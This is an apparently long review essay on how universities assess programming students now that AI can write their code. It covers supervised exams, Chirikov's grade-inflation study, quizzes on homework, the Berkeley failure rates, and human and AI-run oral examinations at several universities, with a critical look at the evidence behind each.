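Suspicion of AI use can do harm even when no student is wrongly found guilty. Many instructors told the MIT committee that having to police AI use was damaging their relationship with students, and students said they feared false accusations. The committee calls detection software "quite unreliable" and recommends against relying on it, partly because it may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or neurodivergent students for AI text. That concern is about prose, and it is unclear how far it applies to code.

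Racovan and colleagues argue that detection should lean heavily towards caution, because a missed case harms only that student's learning while a false accusation can damage a record for years. Their point about false accusations is convincing, but missed cases affect other students too. An instructor in Zhang and colleagues' survey called limits on AI unenforceable and unfair, since students who follow them fall behind classmates who don't. As long as homework counts for much of the grade, a course that rarely accuses anyone leaves honest students at a disadvantage.

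## What happens when grades move to supervised exams and AI is allowed in homework?

A teacher who can't tell whether a student or a model wrote a take-home program can stop basing the grade on it. In a common new arrangement, homework counts for little or students are allowed to use AI for it, and most of the grade comes from supervised exams, taken on paper or on locked-down computers.

The relative weight of homework and exams makes a big difference to grades. Suppose one student writes her own programs and scores 80% on both homework and exams. Her classmate hands in AI-written programs and scores 100% on homework and 50% on exams. If homework makes up 60% of the grade, both finish with 80%. If it makes up 20%, she still gets 80% and he gets 60%. The 60% is a better guide to what he can do alone, but he has missed the same amount of practice under either weighting.

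### How courses divide the work

Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has gone furthest. *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course* (Overklift and Zaidman, 2026) describes a ten-week Java course there for about 500 first-year students. The weekly programming assignments are optional and earn no marks. In the last week, students sit a theory exam and a three-hour programming exam. In the programming exam, they write a small application on a computer with the course slides and the Java documentation but no other internet access.

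Other courses keep some marks for homework. Sul Ross State University's *CSR 1309 001* (2026), a Texas syllabus, lets students use AI on some assignments if they disclose it and forbids it on others. Students take closed-book quizzes in class, on paper or on classroom machines. Joyner's *CS1301* (2026), the syllabus for Georgia Tech's online introductory course, includes six programming quizzes monitored remotely through Honorlock and two in-person exams for which students reserve a seat.

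Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at UC Berkeley, gives credit for handing homework in on time, whether or not the answers are right. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, he thinks marking for correctness gives students a huge incentive to use AI and penalises honest students. He calls his method "not a very good system" but has found no better one.

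Supervised programming exams need rooms and computers, which a computer testing centre can provide. This is a supervised room of locked-down machines that many courses share. Students book a time to sit their exam, so a course of 500 students needs far fewer than 500 computers. Students who sit the exam early can tell the others what was in it, so the software has to give each student a different version, such as a maze with the walls in different places. UC San Diego's *CSE 29* (2026), a systems programming course, uses PrairieLearn, a platform that can generate such versions, for its problem sets and skill demonstrations.

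Universities without enough exam rooms could use lockdown browsers, which restrict what students can do on their own computers during an exam. The MIT committee thinks the university should study them, but finds the current ones buggy and too much like surveillance. For now it prefers exams supervised by a person in the room, and wants MIT to provide more space for them, including rooms with AI-free computers.

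### Sydney's two kinds of assessment

The University of Sydney (2024) applied the same idea to every subject, announcing that AI would be allowed by default from the start of 2025, except in exams and tests or where teachers chose otherwise. From the second semester of 2025, each assessment would be either secure or open.

Secure assessments take place in person and under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are unsupervised, and teachers may no longer ban or restrict AI in them, according to slides from the University of Sydney. A take-home maze program would be an open assessment, so a teacher could advise students to write it themselves but could not punish anyone who pasted in a model's answer. MIT's committee still offers teachers the option of a ban, although it doubts that anyone can enforce one outside class.

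The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* uses secure assessment mainly at the level of the whole degree and open assessment mainly in individual courses. The university therefore has to check at certain points, but not in every piece of work, that students have the skills their degree certifies. This requires fewer exams, but a student might copy the homework in an algorithms course and discover much later that she can't write a search algorithm. The approach was still in place in August 2026, when the University of Sydney (2026) proposed to plan more assessment across whole degrees.

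### Where grades rose after ChatGPT

One argument for moving marks away from homework is that AI has raised grades without students learning more. Igor Chirikov, who led the survey on cheating in *Science*, looked for evidence of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026). He analysed more than 500,000 grades from a large, selective public university in Texas, covering 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025.

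Chirikov first measured how much of each course AI could do. He used a model to list the tasks students had to complete, based on syllabuses from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. He then calculated the share of tasks that involved writing or coding, which averaged 24%, and compared how grades changed after 2022 in courses with many such tasks and in courses with few. Anything that raised grades across the whole university would affect both groups, so the comparison removes its effect.

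His main result is that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses more exposed to AI. This figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with one that has none. Most courses are in between, and the estimate implies a rise of about three points for a course with the average share of such tasks. The share of A grades in the average course went from 44% in autumn 2022 to 48% in autumn 2025.

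Chirikov then split the courses by how much homework counted. Where it made up 30% of the grade or less, the share of A grades rose about 2 percentage points more in courses full of writing and coding than in courses without any, a difference that could easily be chance. Where homework counted for more, the difference was about 18 points. If AI had helped students learn more, or if stronger students had moved into these courses, grades should also have risen where exams decided them. Chirikov concludes that AI was doing the homework. He cites a 2025 study of an Israeli university by Hausman and colleagues, which also found that grades rose in courses that assessed students at home.

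This is good evidence about homework in general but weak evidence about programming. Only about 21 of the 319 courses had any coding tasks. For coding alone, the estimated effect on A grades was a rise of 3 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 22 to a rise of about 28. The study covers one university and has no record of who used AI. Chirikov also fixed each course's homework weight at its 2022 level. Some instructors who relied on homework then may have since moved to exams, which would make his estimate too low.

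AI did not seem to help failing students pass, either. The share of D and F grades hardly changed with exposure to AI, and the extra A grades came mostly from students who would otherwise have got an A− or a B+.

### Quizzes about the homework

A short quiz on a student's own maze program tests whether she understood it more directly than a general exam does. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (Chung, 2026) reports a trial of this approach in autumn 2025, in an upper-level course on evolutionary computation and deep learning at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan.

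Students could use AI on the programming assignments. With each submission, they had to state how much of the code AI had generated, and whether they understood every part and could change it themselves. Right after each deadline, they took a supervised, closed-book quiz on paper. Chung cut the value of most assignments from 5% of the grade to 2%, and made the quiz on each one worth 5%. The quizzes and the final exam together made up 55% of the grade.

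In the quizzes, students had to outline their algorithm, fill in missing lines, explain part of the code or work out what a program would print. For the maze, a teacher might give students `shortest_route` without the line containing `popleft`, ask them to complete it, and then ask which route the program would return with `pop` instead.

Chung found almost no relationship between students' reported AI use and their results. The correlation was 0.11 for the total course score and ranged from −0.16 to 0.13 for the four quizzes. He concludes that the quizzes reduced the risk of offloading.

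The data can't support that conclusion. The course had only 14 students, so the measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.6. Heavy AI use could have been associated with much worse results or much better ones. There was also no comparison group without quizzes, so even a correlation reliably measured at zero wouldn't show that the quizzes caused it. Students reported their own AI use to the instructor who graded them, which may have led some to understate it.

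The survey answers are more useful, though they come from the same 14 people. Thirteen said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code. One asked for more quizzes. Another felt held back because they had used AI to keep up with classmates instead of exploring their own ideas.

Thirteen of the 14 were graduate students, and Chung designed the scheme for people who can already program. Beginners who can explain a program may still be unable to write one, so in an introductory course the quiz would also need a question that requires students to write a program from scratch.

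### The failures at Berkeley

In spring 2026, 35.3% of students in UC Berkeley's CS 10 and 10.6% of those in CS 61A received an F. Neither course had failed more than 10% of its students in spring 2024 or spring 2025. The student newspaper, *The Daily Californian*, reported the figures, and UCLA Faculty Association's *Sliding into a problem* (2026) reproduces part of its article. Instructors named students' growing reliance on AI, weak preparation in mathematics and a shortage of teaching staff as possible causes.

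CS 10's exams were not supervised, so its students can't have copied their homework and then failed a supervised exam. According to the course's *Syllabus*, students took three exams at home, with notes and no time limit beyond a 48-hour window. They could retake each exam twice and keep their best score on every question.

The marking scheme also made it hard to fail through exams alone. Students needed 240 of 400 points to pass. Labs, projects and attendance were worth 250, so a student with full marks for those could score zero on every exam and still pass with a D. The course barred students from using AI to generate code or check solutions. Anyone caught cheating on an exam received an immediate F, and the minimum penalty for cheating on a project was a negative score.

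An F in CS 10 could therefore mean that a student had learned little, had stopped handing in work or had cheated, and the published percentages don't separate these. Catching more cheating would have raised the failure rate even if students knew as much as in earlier years. If AI had left students unable to program, some would have failed without breaking any rules. The instructors know their students and may well be right that AI played a part, but the percentages aren't enough to confirm it.

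The increase in CS 10 is still too large to be chance. The course had one lab section and one discussion section, so the class was probably small. But even in a class of 51, a 35.3% failure rate would mean 18 failures, compared with about five at a 10% rate. The change in CS 61A is less certain, because its earlier failure rates could have been just under 10%, and a rise from there to 10.6% would mean little.

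Berkeley may also be unusual, since failing grades had not become more common by autumn 2025 in the Texas courses Chirikov studied. Neither university's figures show whether moving grades to supervised exams helps students, because CS 10 hadn't done so and Chirikov didn't study courses that changed their assessment.

### Will students still practise?

Supervised exams protect grades better than they protect learning. The MIT committee reports that many instructors are already giving exams more weight or having students write and code in class. It warns that if exams count for too much, students will have less reason to put effort into the long problem sets and projects, where they learn most. Exams also leave little time for thought, and the committee worries that an MIT degree would come to represent good exam results instead of the ability to solve hard problems independently.

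The warning assumes that students practise mainly for marks. A student who expects to write a search program in an exam has a reason to practise writing one, even if the homework earns nothing. Delft's course depends on that incentive. But the Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues studied sat closed-book exams every month and faced entrance exams that mattered far more than homework, and many still seem to have copied their homework and done worse as a result.

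A student who wrongly thinks she understands the material may also see no need to practise until she does badly in the exam. Early tests can help her discover the gaps in her understanding sooner. Delft has an exam in week 5 and a mock programming exam in week 8, two weeks before the real one, and students can earn a small bonus for doing well. This seems sensible, though Overklift and Zaidman did not test whether it makes students do more of the optional assignments.

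MIT's committee would rather have instructors decide what students should be able to do and then find ways to assess it. It suggests semester-long portfolios, oral exams, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class. These take more staff time, so the committee also wants more teaching assistants and raises the possibility of smaller classes. It opposes capping the number of A grades because more competition for them would make AI shortcuts more tempting. As a thought experiment, it considered abolishing grades, which would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

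Others object to what exams measure. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) argues that exams without technology test students' skills poorly. Chirikov makes the related point that software projects take weeks of work, which a timed exam can't reproduce. In an hour, a student can write a breadth-first search but can't build a game around it, find out the design was a mistake and start again.

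Supervised exams can still allow technology, however. Under Sydney's rules, an examiner could let students use a coding agent in a secure assessment and watch how they work with it. This could also help disabled students. Morgan (2026) argues in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* that many of them learn with the same AI tools that universities now treat as a threat to integrity. A blanket ban in exams could take away a tool a student has relied on all term, so courses would need to decide in advance which tools to permit as disability adjustments.

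### Three lessons about AI's mistakes

Some courses are changing what they teach as well as how they grade it. At Delft, Overklift and Zaidman worried that first-year students would see no point in learning to program now that they could vibe code, which means having an AI build software without studying the code it writes. In 2025 they added three demonstrations to their lectures.

In the first lecture, the instructors showed ChatGPT, running on the then new GPT-5, correctly defining a prime number and then deciding whether particular numbers were prime. It was mostly right, but it said the ninth number was not prime when it was, and admitted the mistake when asked if it was sure. Students who knew what a prime number was could see why they needed that knowledge, even if they had never programmed.

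The second demonstration came in week 4, after students had learned how Java decides whether two objects are equal. The lecturers asked ChatGPT to write a class called `Person`, including a method that compares two people. The important difference from the version taught in class was one line:

```java
if (!(obj instanceof Person)) return false;           // ChatGPT
if (this.getClass() != obj.getClass()) return false;  // the lecture
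```

ChatGPT's line accepts any object that is a person, including special kinds of person, while the lecturers' line accepts only objects of exactly the same class. Suppose another programmer later adds a `Student` class, with a student number and a comparison method written in ChatGPT's style. Comparing Ann the person with Ann the student gives "equal", because a student is a person, but comparing them the other way round gives "not equal", because a person need not be a student. Java requires both answers to agree. The program compiles without a warning, and a test of `Person` alone would not catch the error, because it appears only after somebody adds the second class.

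Near the end of the course, the lecturers gave ChatGPT an old programming exam and marked its answer in class with the official marking scheme. The program looked good at first but earned only about 6.7 out of 10. It had incomplete tests, duplicated code, little documentation and a mistake in a formula. Overklift and Zaidman report that some of the mistakes surprised students, who had been quick to trust the code.

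They conclude that universities should not replace the introductory course with a vibe-coding course. The demonstrations are a good way to explain why details matter, but the conclusion is based on the lecturers' impressions. They didn't test whether students afterwards checked AI code more carefully or practised more. A score of 6.7 would normally be a pass in the Netherlands, so a sceptical student could draw the opposite lesson. Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, so a teacher who uses these mistakes to justify the course will have to keep finding harder examples.

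### A course about coding agents

Brown University went further with Agentic Studio, a course that Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Michael Littman taught in spring 2026. Small teams of students built software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Brown University, *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education*, 2026). Students needed at least one earlier computer science course, and about 80 applied for around 20 places.

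The first project was Tetris. Students in one of Brown's introductory courses usually take more than a week to write it, while an agent takes a few seconds. The instructors then asked for a version in which the pieces rise from the bottom of the screen. Claude began to make mistakes, and students had to work out where its program still depended on pieces falling. Later projects included a messaging app and a program that checks whether a student has met the requirements for a computer science degree.

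Much of the work was deciding what the software should do and checking that it did. For the degree checker, students first designed the program and criticised each other's designs in the roles of designer, manager and client. Later, the instructors ran every student's program against every other student's tests, which exposes weak tests as well as weak programs. In another class, students prompted an agent once using only first-course knowledge and once using more advanced ideas, and compared the resulting programs.

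Students also had to explain and defend their code in reviews, as professional programmers do, and say what they themselves had contributed. They kept journals and handed in their conversations with Claude.

In early findings published in Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026), the instructors reported that most students worried they didn't understand their own programs, and most feared that beginners would learn less if introductory courses used agents. Most had set personal limits on how much they used agents. Students found the peer reviews valuable and generally took up testing and good design. Some ran into limits on their $20-a-month Claude plans, so the instructors had to cut parts of later assignments.

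These views come from a small group who volunteered for an experiment, and there was no comparison class or test of what they had learned. Their worries are consistent with the trial in which computing students who used an agent later knew less about their own code. The Brown students also had reviews, which might reduce that loss, but the course wasn't set up to measure whether they did.

### Do most students still need to write complex programs by hand?

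The MIT committee raises this question but leaves the answer to individual departments. Teachers need an answer to decide what to put in a supervised exam. If students will always have an agent, a test of writing code without one may measure a skill they no longer need.

The Brown instructors give several reasons to spend less time on writing code. Fisler expects employers to want students who can use agents, even for internships. Brown students also write software for research groups and local charities, where an inexperienced student with an agent can do real damage, so learning to use agents carefully is partly a matter of safety. The instructors also argue that writing code has long taken time away from other parts of software development, such as defining the task, understanding the data and designing tests. Agents could free time for these. They could also let students attempt much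 larger projects, which is one reason MIT's committee wants more project-based teaching.

Many people who take a programming course will never work as programmers. A geographer who wants the shortest route between two villages needs a program that gives the right answer and a way to check it, but may never need to know why the program takes the oldest route from its queue first.

The first argument for writing code by hand is that it prepares students to do that check. The geographer could catch some mistakes by testing the program on small maps she has solved herself. But if every road on those maps is the same length, a program that minimises the number of roads instead of the total distance will pass. She has to know enough about the algorithm to think of testing roads of different lengths. Overklift and Zaidman argue that students need deep knowledge to recognise wrong or poor code. Shen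 and Tamkin's results also suggest this, since the people who worked without AI met more errors and later did better on questions about finding them.

Both sides largely agree that beginners should learn to program by hand. The Brown instructors required earlier programming experience for Agentic Studio. In autumn 2026 they planned an experimental section for complete novices, who would still learn to program by hand but would also do some projects with agents. Delft plans to use AI much more heavily in courses after the introductory one. Hardly anyone in this debate proposes that students skip writing short programs like `shortest_route`. The two sides disagree about how many of these a student should write, and about whether most students should go on to write large programs unaided.

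That depends on whether people can learn to judge code by specifying, testing and reviewing it, without first writing a lot of it. None of the experiments described so far shows whether they can. A useful experiment would have two groups of beginners spend the same number of hours, one writing programs by hand and the other directing and reviewing an agent, and then ask both to find faults in unfamiliar code without AI. It would have to last at least a semester, because students have barely started learning to review code after an hour.

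Until somebody runs that experiment, a course can test both writing code and finding mistakes in an agent's code in the same supervised exam. Students could first write a breadth-first search from an empty file. They could then get an agent's program for the cheapest route, which marks squares as visited too early and still chooses the tunnel, and build a maze that exposes the mistake. The teacher could even allow AI for the second part, since a student who can't say what the program should do will have trouble telling whether the agent has fixed it.

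## Can every student be asked to explain the code they handed in?

Besides setting new problems in a supervised exam, a teacher can ask each student to explain the program she submitted. Whether she wrote it, bought it, pasted it from a model or changed lines at random until the tests passed, she has to answer the same questions herself, on the spot. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on assessing computing students, gives this as the main strength of live questioning. The most consistent objection at the workshop was that it doesn't scale to large classes.

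If every student has to explain their code, nobody has to prove where it came from, so honest students aren't accused of cheating. They can still do badly, as the Finnish beginners who couldn't describe their own loops would have.

### Three questions about the maze program

An examiner might ask the student who submitted `shortest_route` what a particular line is for, why she designed the program as she did, and what a specific change would do.

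| Topic | Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | When does your program reach `return None`? | "When the queue is empty. By then it has extended every route it could, so there's no way to the exit." | "When there's an error." |
| Design choice | Why does your queue hold whole routes and not just squares? | "I have to return the route. With squares alone, I'd know I had reached the exit but not how. I could also have noted which square each one was reached from and traced back." | "Because breadth-first search uses a queue." |
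| Effect of a change | What happens if you list the move down before the move right? | "The route can't get longer, because shorter ones still leave the queue first. If two routes tie, I might get the other one." | "It goes down whenever it can, so it may take a longer way round." |

The weak answer about the design is true but doesn't answer the question. The weak answer about the change describes depth-first search, so the student has probably mixed up the two methods. The examiner can also follow up on a strong answer, for example by asking for the smallest maze in which the two versions return different routes. (It is an empty grid of two squares by two, with the start and exit at opposite corners.)

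### What it costs when people ask the questions

Oral exams are coming back in many subjects. Fortune (2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell in which students defend their work aloud to an instructor, without a laptop. Oral exams can save staff time in small classes. *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) estimates that an oral exam took three hours to prepare and 30 minutes per student, while an open-book home exam took a working day to prepare and about 20 minutes per student to mark. The oral exam took less time for classes below about 30 students, and the home exam took less for classes of about 40 or more.

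Introductory courses are often much larger. *Oral Exams at Scale in Introductory Computing* (Ellis, Chao and colleagues, 2026), cited by Sarne and colleagues, describes a course of 628 students in which each student took two five-minute oral exams, given by 21 staff. The exams took about 180 staff hours in total, of which questioning accounted for about 105. That is about 17 minutes of staff time per student, or eight and a half hours for each member of staff. At the same rate, a five-minute check on each of twelve weekly assignments would take about 1,080 hours, more than 50 for each examiner.

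*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly checks in a smaller class, an introductory course at Utah State University with 96 students in autumn 2025. Students could use AI freely on their programs, but they had a 15-minute interview within 48 hours of each deadline, usually with a teaching assistant. The interviewer asked why they had made particular decisions and had them run the program on test cases. The interview made up 70% of the assignment grade and the code the other 30%. Twelve assignments meant up to 288 hours of interviews, or three hours per student. To make room for them, the instructor cancelled one of the three weekly classes and moved the lectures to video.

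Exam scores were about 2% higher than in the 2023 and 2024 classes, which had banned AI, but the difference could easily be chance. The students also pasted in much more of their code than the 2024 class had. Fowles and colleagues conclude that the interviews appear to limit the harm from AI. That is possible, but no class in the study allowed AI without interviews, and the course moved to video lectures at the same time. Some students in the earlier classes probably used AI despite the ban, which would make the classes look more alike.

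### Nerves and uneven marking

Students often fear oral exams, but the evidence on how they feel afterwards is fairly reassuring. *Oral Exams in Shift to Remote Learning* (Sabin, Jin and Smith, 2021) surveyed students in three introductory computing courses and found that feelings such as enjoyment and pride scored higher on average than anxiety or anger. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites work in courses with hundreds of students, where stress fell after the first oral exam and students of different backgrounds reported good experiences. These findings do not show that the marks were fair.

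Consistent marking is harder to achieve. In the course of 628 students, a student's scores on the two exams had a correlation of only 0.34. If *r* is the correlation between two single exams, the average of *k* exams should correlate with the average of another *k* by about

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34, averaging two exams gives a reliability of 0.51, and it takes eight exams to reach 0.8, a common target for a reliable grade. Examiners are only partly responsible for the low reliability, because a student may understand one topic better than another, but a course grade has to average over topics too.

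Teachers can reduce the part of the problem that examiners cause. Melbourne CSHE's *From code to conversation* describes a large IT course at the University of Melbourne in which two examiners assess each student and mark independently. The course averages their marks, trains every examiner for two hours before each round and records all sessions. These steps should make the marks fairer, but using two examiners per student doubles the examiners' hours.

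### Questions a computer can write from the code

Software can ask students some questions about their code without an examiner. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* proposed that once a program passes its tests, the autograder should ask the student about it. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) explains that such systems fill in question templates with facts from the program's structure or from what happens when it runs.

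For the maze program, a template might ask how many iterations the `while` loop starts on the small maze. The software finds the answer, eight, by running the student's code. It could then offer seven (the squares on the route), nine (the squares marked) and twelve (the open squares) as wrong choices, each of which would reveal a particular mistake.

With automated questions, every student is marked to the same standard at almost no cost. The answers are also somewhat informative, as the Finnish students' were. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* reports that students who repeatedly get such questions wrong also have more trouble writing the program and tend to tinker their way to a solution.

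These questions mostly test whether a student can read code. It is easy to generate a question from a template about which line ends the loop, but hard to generate one about why a student stored whole routes. The multiple-choice format also doesn't allow follow-up on a vague answer, and a student at home can paste the question into a model. The format suits practice or supervised quizzes like the ones Chung gave in Michigan.

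### An AI examiner at Bar-Ilan

Sarne and colleagues built an AI examiner that can respond to what a student writes. In spring 2026 it questioned the 247 students in Bar-Ilan's operating systems course about three exercises, in 546 sittings.

Before each exercise opened, the system drafted question topics, such as whether a program checks for failure when it starts a new process. Staff removed about 15% of them, including any whose questions students could answer from the instructions alone. Students could use AI to write their programs but could not change them after the deadline. Each student then booked a slot in an examination room with no invigilator, where two cameras recorded them and the computer blocked the browser and other programs.

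The examiner, a Claude model, received the student's code and a short list of topics. It asked three questions about particular lines, which the screen highlighted, and the student typed the answers. The student had 16 minutes, not counting the time the model took to write. The examiner scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more made the next question harder, and a score of 2.5 or less made it easier.

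One student's program reacted to signals, which are short messages that interrupt a running program. The examiner asked why the function that received a signal was empty and the printing happened elsewhere. The student answered that printing inside the function would make the signals hard to track and the code ugly to maintain. The answer earned a 3 because its reasons were sensible but left out the main one, which is that printing inside such a function is unsafe. The student's next two answers earned a 4 and a 5.

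Two more models then graded the work separately. One read the code but not the conversation, and gave a code score. The other read the conversation and, apart from lines the examiner had quoted, not the code. It scored the answers again and converted them into an oral score, giving more credit for harder questions. Keeping the two apart should stop tidy code from raising the marks for a poor explanation. A fixed formula produced the grade:

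```
final grade = 0.75 × oral score + 0.25 × code score
```

The student in the example got 91 for the oral part. With a code score of 82, the class median on that exercise, the final grade would be 89.

The system also rated whether students talked about the code as its author would, but it showed this rating only to staff and left it out of the grade. One student's code looked machine-written, but the student explained it step by step and got an oral score of 92. Another could not explain a `break` statement in the script they submitted, then said they hadn't written that line, and still got 69. With a code score of 90, an oral score of 69 would give a final grade of 74. The student's other answers may have been better, but the case shows that a student can fail to explain part of a program and still keep most of the marks.

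### How far to trust the grades

On the third exercise, which covered the whole class, students' oral scores correlated with their average grades across their degree (0.419). Their code scores for the same programs had almost no correlation with those grades (0.045), and the oral and code scores were unrelated to each other. The oral scores were widely spread, from 15 to 93 on the second exercise, while the automated test scores were bunched at the top.

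This is good evidence that the conversation measures something about the student that the code doesn't, but weaker evidence that it measures understanding of the code. Students who write fluently may do well both in a typed exam and in the rest of their degree. Longer answers earned higher scores, and adjusting for length cut their correlation with average grades from 0.415 to 0.349. No human examiner graded the same students, so nobody knows how often a teacher would have given a different grade.

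The researchers set five criteria for success before analysing any exam data, and the results met four. The unmet criterion was that students who expected automated tests to decide their grade would score higher on those tests than students who expected the AI exam. The median score was 100 in both groups, so the tests could not show a difference.

Typing lets students revise an explanation and avoids the errors that speech software makes with names in code, but it puts slow typists under pressure. Students ran out of time in about one sitting in ten, though the system still graded whatever they had typed.

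The models also made mistakes. Students filed 23 appeals, and staff upheld 16, including all five that concerned the oral exam. On the third exercise, the code reviewer deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. The course gave the points back to everyone affected.

Five repeat gradings of the same conversation usually fell within five points of each other. But students' oral scores on two different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31, close to the 0.34 between exams given by people. One AI sitting, like one exam given by a person, is therefore an unreliable basis for a grade, but model use for each additional sitting costs at most about $1.37.

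Staff time is the larger expense. The teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system, and other staff work, such as checking topics and sampling the recordings, brought the total to about 54. Building the system took about another 80 hours.

| | Course of 628 students | Utah State | Bar-Ilan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Staff | Mostly teaching assistants | AI |
| Exams per student | Two of 5 minutes | Up to twelve of 15 minutes | About two of 16 minutes |
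| Time spent on questioning | 105 hours | Up to 288 hours | 146 hours, by the AI |
| Total staff time | About 180 hours | At least the interviews | About 54 hours, plus 80 to build the system |
| Staff time per student | 17 minutes | Up to 3 hours or more | 13 minutes, or 33 including building |

In its first term, the Bar-Ilan system took nearly 146 staff hours, including the time to build it. Human examiners would have needed 146 hours just to ask the questions, and more to read the code, grade the answers and write feedback. The system saves time later, because checking the topics takes staff as long for 100 students as for 1,000.

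### Spoken exams at New York University

An AI examiner can also question students. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes one used for the final exam of a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school. The teachers had noticed that students who handed in good analyses often couldn't talk through a single decision in class. The AI examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The course was not about programming, and the examiner worked from a description of each student's project, not from the work itself.

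Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each graded the transcripts on five criteria. In the autumn, Gemini's initial scores averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's 13.0, and all three models gave the same score on a criterion only 29% of the time. Each model then read the others' scores and reasons and could change its own scores, which raised exact agreement to 74%. In the spring, exact agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

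Agreement reached this way doesn't show that the grades were right, because the models may just have moved towards each other. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the autumn exams. The instructor's grades were close to Gemini's generous ones, but after reading the evidence the stricter models quoted, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal. A proper check would have examiners grade without seeing the models' reasons.

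The early exams had other problems, and instructions to the model did not fix all of them. In the autumn, 31% of the examiner's questioning turns contained two or more separate questions. A check written in ordinary code cut this to 11%. When told to choose a case study at random, the examiner chose the same one in six of seven exams, so students could have warned each other about it. The spring version drew the case at random in code. The examiner also interrupted students who were thinking to ask whether they were still there. The spring version waited longer before interrupting, but students still complained about the interruptions.

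About two thirds of students in both terms agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but more than half would have preferred a written one. The share who found it more stressful than a written exam fell from 83% to 63% after the changes. The share who considered the examiner fair rose from 33% in the autumn to 56% in the spring. One international student said the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. Bar-Ilan let students choose between Hebrew and English, which helps some of them, but neither project has fully tested whether its scores are equally fair to different groups.

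### Passing by rehearsal

A student who submits a model's program can ask the same model for twenty likely questions about it, with answers, and practise until she sounds fluent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer fails after one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who can handle any follow-up has learned the material. Sarne and colleagues argue that preparing with a model means studying the code, and that a prepared explanation is unlikely to cover design choices or hypothetical changes. Both arguments are plausible, but neither project tested them. At Bar-Ilan, students who sat an exam later did not score higher than those who went first, which suggests that hearing about the questions from classmates gave little advantage. This result does not show whether rehearsing with a model helped.

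Students can probably rehearse answers more easily for short programs. The Bar-Ilan exercises could run to several files, which gives an examiner many possible questions. The maze function has about 20 lines, and a current model could predict most of the good questions about it, including the three in the table above. A student could learn the answers without being able to write the search herself. The problem is therefore worst in introductory courses, where programs are short and students most need to practise writing them.

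Students may also get outside help during the exam. The New York students took it at home and recorded themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully prevent a second AI from feeding answers through a headset. Holding the exam in a supervised room removes most of that risk, but students can still rehearse beforehand.

The workshop report raises the possibility of having students modify their own homework during the exam. If a student has said that listing the moves in a different order can't lengthen the route, she could draw a maze, predict the result for each order and run both versions. She could then change the program to return the number of steps instead of the route, with the examiner watching. This is much harder to memorise than an explanation, but it takes longer. In a class of 628, each extra minute per student adds about ten hours of questioning.
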